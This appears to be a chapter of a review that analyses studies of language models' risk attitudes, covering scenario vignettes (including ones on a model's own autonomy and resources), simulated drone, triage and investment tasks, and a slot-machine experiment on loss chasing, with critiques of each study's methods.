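A risk attitude measured on coin flips for tokens is useful only if it predicts what a model does in situations closer to its work. Unlike bare gambles, those situations have a purpose and people who bear the consequences, and one decision often follows another, so earlier wins and losses can influence later choices. Mikaelson and colleagues tested how a description of the situation affected the same models that had chosen between tokens and dollars. Two other groups had models act in simulations and play a slot machine.

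### Thirteen described decisions

Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 short scenarios. Each gives the model a role and a choice between a sure result and a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. The sure result varies from prompt to prompt, as in a price list.

| Decision | Possible outcomes of the risky option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return of a teachers' pension fund | 12% or 2% | 7% |
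| Grain harvest per hectare in a drought | 7 or 1 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Extra years of life for patients | 15 or 2 | 8.5 |
| Years needed to build a subway extension | 3 or 12 | 7.5 |
| Average test score in a school district | 82 or 58 | 70 |
| Biodiversity index of a national park | 85 or 35 | 60 |
| Decisions out of 100 that the AI may make without review | 80 or 10 | 45 |
| The AI's monthly users | 50 or 2 million | 26 million |
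| The AI's processing speed | 200 or 30 teraflops | 115 |
| The AI's daily energy supply | 150 or 40 megawatt-hours | 95 |
| The AI's user satisfaction score | 88 or 45 | 66.5 |
| The AI's accuracy with a new dataset | 95% or 60% | 77.5% |
| The AI's task completion rate with new tools | 92% or 50% | 71% |

Most models were close to risk-neutral on most vignettes. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, with a certainty equivalent more than 20% below the expected value in six of the 13. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had one that low only for the pension fund.

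The 20% line is a poor way to compare vignettes because their outcomes lie at different distances from the average. On the school question, even a sure 58, the gamble's worst outcome, is only 17% below the expected value. To reach the line on the dataset question, a model would have to accept a sure accuracy of 62% when the gamble's worst outcome is 60%.

The medical vignette does not clearly involve risk. With the riskier drug, half of the patients live 15 more years and the other half live two, so a policymaker who recommends it for everyone knows in advance how many years patients will live in total. A preference for the other drug may reflect concern about unequal outcomes instead of risk aversion.

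### Predicting described choices from bare gambles

To make the vignettes comparable, Mikaelson and colleagues placed each certainty equivalent on a scale from 0, the gamble's worst outcome, to 1, its best, with the expected value always at 0.5. They used each model's choices between bare dollar gambles to predict where its certainty equivalent would fall for a gamble with the same size and spread as the vignette. If the observed position differed from the prediction by clearly more than half a step in the sure amount, they concluded that the context had changed the choice. They applied the same test to eight of the token tasks, for 21 tasks in all.

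| Model | Position on the smallest and largest bare gambles | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | More cautious on the pension fund only |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.48 | More cautious on the pension fund only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 to 0.46 | More cautious on the pension fund only |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 to 0.48 | None, or the pension fund only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 to 0.46 | More cautious on nine of 13 vignettes |
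| Kimi K3 | 0.34 to 0.40 | Differs by scenario |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 to 0.43 | Less cautious on all 21 tasks, reliably on 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Close to neutral on the token and AI tasks |

The paper gives both answers for Sonnet 5. It omits Qwen3 8B because that model's answers to the bare gambles were too irregular to base a prediction on.

Bare gambles predict described choices well for the first four models. Llama and GLM are much more cautious on bare gambles than when a prompt supplies a purpose, while Opus 5 is much less cautious. GLM-5.2 is the most cautious model on coin flips for dollars, but Opus 5 is the one that turns down favourable gambles over its own autonomy and reach. The direction of a model's risk attitude is more predictable than its strength, since no scenario made a generally risk-averse model risk-seeking.

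### Pension funds and AI autonomy

The pension fund is the only vignette that made the otherwise neutral models cautious. Part of the reason may be that 7% is not the neutral point for anyone who cares about the fund's final value. Over ten years, a return of 12% multiplies savings by 3.11 and a return of 2% multiplies them by 1.22. The average is 2.16, the same as a sure 8% return, so a manager who maximised expected final wealth would refuse a sure 7.5%. With logarithmic utility over final wealth, the certainty equivalent is 6.9%. In one published reply, GPT-5.6 Sol took a sure 5.5%, which is more cautious than any power utility function with a positive exponent allows.

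The written replies contain sensible reasons for caution. Opus 5 wrote that a pension fund owes fixed sums, that a shortfall hurts retirees more than a surplus helps them, and that the fund can take the gamble only once. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave similar reasons.

Two of Opus 5's replies to the same offer of a sure 5% show how weakly such reasons determine the choice. In both, Opus 5 computed the expected final wealth correctly and mentioned the fund's obligations, yet it took the sure return in one and the gamble in the other. When it took the gamble, it claimed that even an extremely risk-averse investor, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 10 (1 − α in the notation used so far), would value the gamble at about 5.9%. That is right for a single year's return, but the outcome lasts ten years. Calculated over final wealth, the value is about 2.8%, and an investor with a coefficient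 above about 2.8 should prefer the sure 5%.

On autonomy, Opus 5 chose a sure 14 of every 100 decisions made without review over a gamble that averaged 45. It wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake," and argued that a framework that might contain errors is bad to work under, whichever outcome occurs. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a sure 34, they calculated the expected value and took the gamble.

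This is Opus 5's largest departure from its bare-gamble baseline, at −0.44, and it puts the model's position near 0. Opus 5 accepted the sure option at almost every level of autonomy offered, but it is not necessarily averse to risk, because a system that does not value autonomy loses nothing by accepting a sure 14. Wanting as little autonomy as possible would not explain the choices either. A system with that preference would switch to the gamble when the sure level was high, and Mikaelson and colleagues excluded answers that reversed in this way. The choices fit a system that is indifferent to how much autonomy it gets and prefers the option that sounds more reliable.

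### Scenarios with a stated threshold

Mikaelson and colleagues also asked whether cautious answers hold steady when the wording changes, and found that this depends on whether the scenario states what happens if the result is bad. In three scenarios written for the test, the low outcome was simply less of something, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and changes in wording moved the models' position by 0.15 to 0.24. In three matched scenarios, the low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were just as far from expected value, but the same changes in wording moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06.

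A variation on the crop vignette shows the effect of a threshold. Suppose the region needs three tonnes per hectare to avoid a famine, and the adviser cares only about avoiding one. A sure harvest of three tonnes or more prevents the famine, while the gamble prevents it half the time, so the adviser takes the sure harvest. If the sure harvest is below three tonnes, only the gamble can prevent the famine, so the adviser gambles. The adviser therefore switches at exactly three tonnes however the question is worded, although the gamble's expected harvest is four tonnes.

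This behaviour is consistent with expected utility, because the adviser maximises the probability of avoiding a famine. It looks risk-averse only when the researcher measures outcomes in tonnes.

When the scenario has no threshold, the model must decide whether to maximise the quantity or be careful. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that it makes this choice afresh in each reply, so small changes in wording can change the result. For some vignettes, including the crops, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise the quantity. That sentence arguably changes the task, and a sensible adviser would also respond to it. With only three cases of each kind, the explanation is plausible but tentative, as Mikaelson and colleagues say.

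### Older and newer models in seven families

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the same 21 tasks and the same bare gambles on an older model from each of seven families. The next table shows the number of tasks in which the context changed the results. The figures for the last three families come from subtracting the other families' figures from the totals.

| Older model | Newer model | Tasks moved, older | Tasks moved, newer |
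|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | 26 | 39 or 40 |
| All usable tasks | | 65 of 131 | 43 of 141 |

The share of tasks moved by context fell from 50% to 30%, and the number of unusable tasks fell from 16 to 6. The first four families account for the entire fall in the share. In the other three, the number of moved tasks rose by about half.

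Llama and GLM account for much of that rise. Their newer versions are more cautious than the older ones on bare gambles but stay near expected value on many of the described tasks, so the gap between the two kinds of task grew. A task therefore counts as "moved" whether the story moves a model away from expected value or closer to it. The comparison leaves out Opus 5, since Sonnet represents the Claude family. The trend towards consistency is strong in four families but does not hold in all of them.

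#### Reading 13,538 replies

A model may depart from expected value because it cannot calculate it or because it gives something else more weight. To find out which, Mikaelson and colleagues collected all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value in the vignettes and in the task where a person received 10 dollars per token. Two language models from outside the seven families classified each reply without being told which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on every reported category, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.66 to 0.95.

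Most of the older models calculated the expected value and then chose against it. Eleven of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. The calculations were rarely wrong, and errors explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 followed the story over the expected value more often than their successors did.

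The three exceptions were GPT-4o, which stated an expected value in 52% of its departures, Llama 3.3 (31%) and GPT-5.6 (62%). GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may therefore have made many of their departures because they did not calculate the expected value. In the GPT family, the share of all coded replies that stated an expected value rose from 54% to 94%, so the newer model may have improved at both calculating the value and acting on it.

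Among replies that did choose the higher expected value, those from the newer model in all seven families were also more likely to ignore the scenario altogether. The share that did so rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Replies from older models had often discussed the people affected before making the same choice.

The newer models sometimes went beyond simple arithmetic. In 82 of the replies that departed from expected value or that the first screening had marked as miscalculated, the model had calculated something better suited to the problem, such as wealth after ten years of compounding. Of these 82 replies, 73 came from newer models and 74 concerned the pension fund.

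### An arithmetic rule or a trait

Mikaelson and colleagues use these results to argue that the newer models' stability comes from an arithmetic rule rather than anything like a personality. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the same result whether the prompt is written in legal language or in the style of a game show. If models came to rely on this rule, their certainty equivalents should have moved towards the expected value and stopped responding to wording, and both changes did happen together. Older models were also closer to neutral in formats that made the calculation easy. The coded replies show that most older models could already work out the rule's answer, so the change was in how readily models acted on it.

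This could also explain the human-like preferences that researchers found in models from 2023 and 2024. Those models may have picked up human considerations from the wording, while newer models discard them.

Several results do not fit a general rule of maximising expected value. Opus 5, one of the newest models in the study, calculates expected value but treats it as one consideration among several. The threshold scenarios show that a model can be stable without following expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol grew more cautious as the stakes rose, which a model maximising expected value would not do.

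The rule and the trait are also hard to tell apart from choices alone, because expected utility theory does not describe how a chooser arrives at a decision. The distinction matters for prediction because a model that calculates has nothing to calculate when a decision comes without payoffs and probabilities, so it could behave quite differently there than it does on lotteries.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's written explanation may justify a choice that had another cause. They read the explanations in the replies, not the models' separate reasoning traces. The two opposite answers to the 5% pension offer illustrate the problem, since both include nearly the same considerations. The coding reliably shows that newer models write less about the scenario. To show that the scenario no longer influences them, researchers would have to change its details and check that the choices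 stay the same. The vignettes provide some of this evidence, because choices in four families stayed near the bare-gamble prediction.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

The three simulated tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test how steadily models choose give no odds to multiply. The same six models from 2025 and 100 people completed them:

- **Drone:** Steer a drone across a grid with walls while a hidden wind pushes it sideways.
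- **Triage:** Watch a patient's changing vital signs and assign one of five levels of urgency.
- **Investment:** Study the recent prices of three assets and divide a portfolio between them.

Sun and colleagues placed each decision on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. They estimated how the decision changed with the participant's own rating of the danger, from 0 to 100, then averaged the expected decision over all possible ratings. This average is meant to distinguish participants who underestimate danger from those who see it and accept it.

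In the triage and investment tasks, the order from most cautious to boldest was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the boldest instead of the most cautious.

Sun and colleagues conclude that risk attitude is a stable property of most models, because the ranking is identical in all three tasks once Grok 4 is left out. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), is then 1.00 (p = 0.017). With all six models it is about 0.62 (p ≈ 0.10), which would not usually count as significant. The p-value for the five models is not valid evidence, because after seeing the results, Sun and colleagues removed the one model that contradicted the hypothesis.

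Grok 4 was the boldest model in one task and the most cautious in the other two. It was also the least consistent at choosing the same action when its danger ratings were similar. This might be a reason to exclude it, but inconsistency should make its rank vary at random, not put it at an extreme in every task.

The stronger evidence is that all six models, including Grok 4, rank in the same order in triage and investment, though this may partly reflect how they use the rating scale. If two models assign the same urgency to every patient, but one rates the danger at 70 and the other at 50, the first appears bolder because it seems to accept more danger for the same action. A model that gives high danger ratings in every task would therefore look bold in every task, even if its actions were ordinary.

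Sun and colleagues' drone measure counts upward and downward moves in the wind as cautious corrections and moves towards the goal as bold, but it may reflect how a model plans a route. The wind pushes the drone only horizontally, and the start and the goal are in the same row, so vertical moves mainly help a drone get round walls. The drone pilots also rated the danger after the flight, when they knew how it had gone.

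Sun and colleagues also report that the models cover only a narrow part of the range of human attitudes, and attribute this to post-training. But six models would show a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups had the same distribution, because six draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.5 standard deviations and 100 draws about 5. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, while each model completed 100 trials, so the estimates for individual people are probably noisier and more spread out.

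### Slot machines with fixed and free bets

When bets follow one another, a player can also respond to earlier results. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 100 dollars each to play a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. The models either had to bet 10 dollars each time or could choose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars, and they could stop whenever they liked. The prompts combined up to five additions, such as the odds, the size of the prize, or an instruction to set a target. Each model played 50 games in each of 64 conditions, for a total of 19,200 games.

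Lee and colleagues use "addiction" to describe behaviour that matches clinical criteria, such as raising bets to recover losses, and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, fixed / free | Average total staked, free bets | Average loss, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 / 5.5 | $128 | $11 |
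| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 / 7.6 | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 / 3.9 | $177 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 / 27.5 | $483 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 / 28.5 | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 / 7.7 | $182 | $17 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets. This comparison exaggerates the role of choice, because a player who bets 10 dollars at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose 100 dollars, and every model stopped earlier on average. A player who can choose the bet and stakes everything has a 70% chance of going bankrupt in a single round. The models lost on average between 9% and 15% of the money they staked, close to the 10% that the machine keeps. The models therefore differed mainly in how much they bet in total.

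To deal with the difference in stakes, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. The fixed group always bet the maximum, and the free group could bet less. Across three commercial models, the free group still went bankrupt more often, by 7 percentage points when the maximum was 10 dollars and by 45 when it was 70. With a maximum of 70 dollars, GPT-4o mini typically made 17 to 20 bets of 15 to 20 dollars. At the machine's odds, those bets lose about 25 to 40 dollars on average, compared with 7 dollars for a single bet of 70.

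#### Choosing again after a loss

A further experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B more control over its bets one step at a time. The bankruptcy rate was 2% when every bet was 70 dollars and 5% when the model chose a stake once and had to keep it. The rate rose to 85% when the model could choose a new stake each round, and was 80% when it could also bet up to its whole balance. With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new stake after a loss.

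Part of the gap comes from games in which the model never bet. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games and Gemma in 21. A smaller stake may have made starting and continuing seem cheaper.

Prospect theory can produce this behaviour if the player keeps judging results from the starting balance. A chooser with the 1992 median parameters would refuse the first bet, because the possible loss weighs more than the prize. After losing 10 dollars, the same chooser would value that loss at −17.1. A bet of 5 dollars, with a 30% chance of bringing the balance back to 100, has a value of −14.3 under the formula. This is better than −17.1, so the chooser bets. In one game that the news agency dpa-AFX described in January 2026, GPT-4.1 mini lost 10 dollars in the first round and then proposed betting the remaining 90 to win it back, although a winning bet of 5 would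 have been enough.

The direct evidence for such loss chasing is weaker than it looks. After a loss, the share of the balance that players bet rose by an average of 58% for free players and 10% for fixed players. But the share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same. Someone who bets 30 of 100 dollars, loses and bets 30 again raises their share from 30% to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. The average also counts every fall in the share as zero, so random variation in the stake pushes it up. Free players' share even rose by 28% after a win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of a shrinking balance and call the measure an indicator of exposure to risk.

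#### Equal losses with different spreads

In a second task, the six models could leave the game or choose between gambles that all lost 10% of the stake on average. The safest had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying 9 times the stake. When the prompt told the models to set their own target, bankruptcies rose from about 19% to 36% of games, and choices of the riskiest gamble rose from at most 32% to about 40% of all choices. Telling the models to maximise their reward made little difference.

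The effect on bankruptcy was large in the four commercial models but only 2 percentage points in Llama and Gemma, within the margin of error. The figures for the riskiest gamble are also unreliable for the two GPT models, because many of their replies broke off before the final decision, and in those cases Lee and colleagues counted the last option mentioned as the choice. In complete replies, the GPT models chose the riskiest gamble about 5% of the time without the target and 20% to 26% of the time with it.

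#### Removing a betting direction

Lee and colleagues also tested whether Gemma and Llama use an internal direction linked to large bets. They computed this direction as the difference between activations in rounds where the stake was unusually high for the balance and round number and activations in rounds where it was unusually low. Adding the direction raised the bets, as earlier steering experiments would suggest. Removing it lowered the average share of the balance that the models bet by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in Llama, which is some evidence that the models normally use it. Adding a different direction, the one that best predicted bet size, had no effect. Lee and colleagues chose the layers where the betting direction worked best, so its effect is probably somewhat overstated.

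### Measured attitudes and behaviour in play

Any risk-neutral or risk-averse player who knows the odds should refuse every bet on this slot machine. Earlier experiments had found several of the same models risk-averse. Llama 3.1 8B was among the most cautious in Buchanan and Foster's original portfolio task, yet it went bankrupt in 72% of its games with free bets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose fitted parameters imply that it would risk 5 dollars only for a prize of about 11, went bankrupt in 48% of its games with free bets. GPT-4o mini's betting is less surprising, because it had already accepted more than half of the unfavourable coin flips that Marks and Vollberg offered it.

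Missing information accounts for some of the contradiction. Only a quarter of the prompts gave both the odds and the size of the prize, so in most games the models could not calculate the expected value. But the prompt gave both in the comparison with equal maximum bets, and models that could choose their stakes still lost more often than those with fixed bets. Telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed this gap, as the arithmetic account predicts, since a calculation helps a model only if the model makes it and acts on it.

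The contradiction is part of a wider question about whether a model's stated preferences, which it reports when asked, agree with its revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) examines this question. Mikaelson and colleagues cite that study and one by Slama and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents. Answers to hypothetical lotteries and vignettes are closer to stated preferences, even though they take the form of choices. The slot machine is closer to observed behaviour because each decision changes the balance available for the next. But it still involves no real money, and Lee and colleagues tested only small or older models from 2024 and 2025. The nearly risk-neutral models of 2026 might stop after the first round or not play at all.
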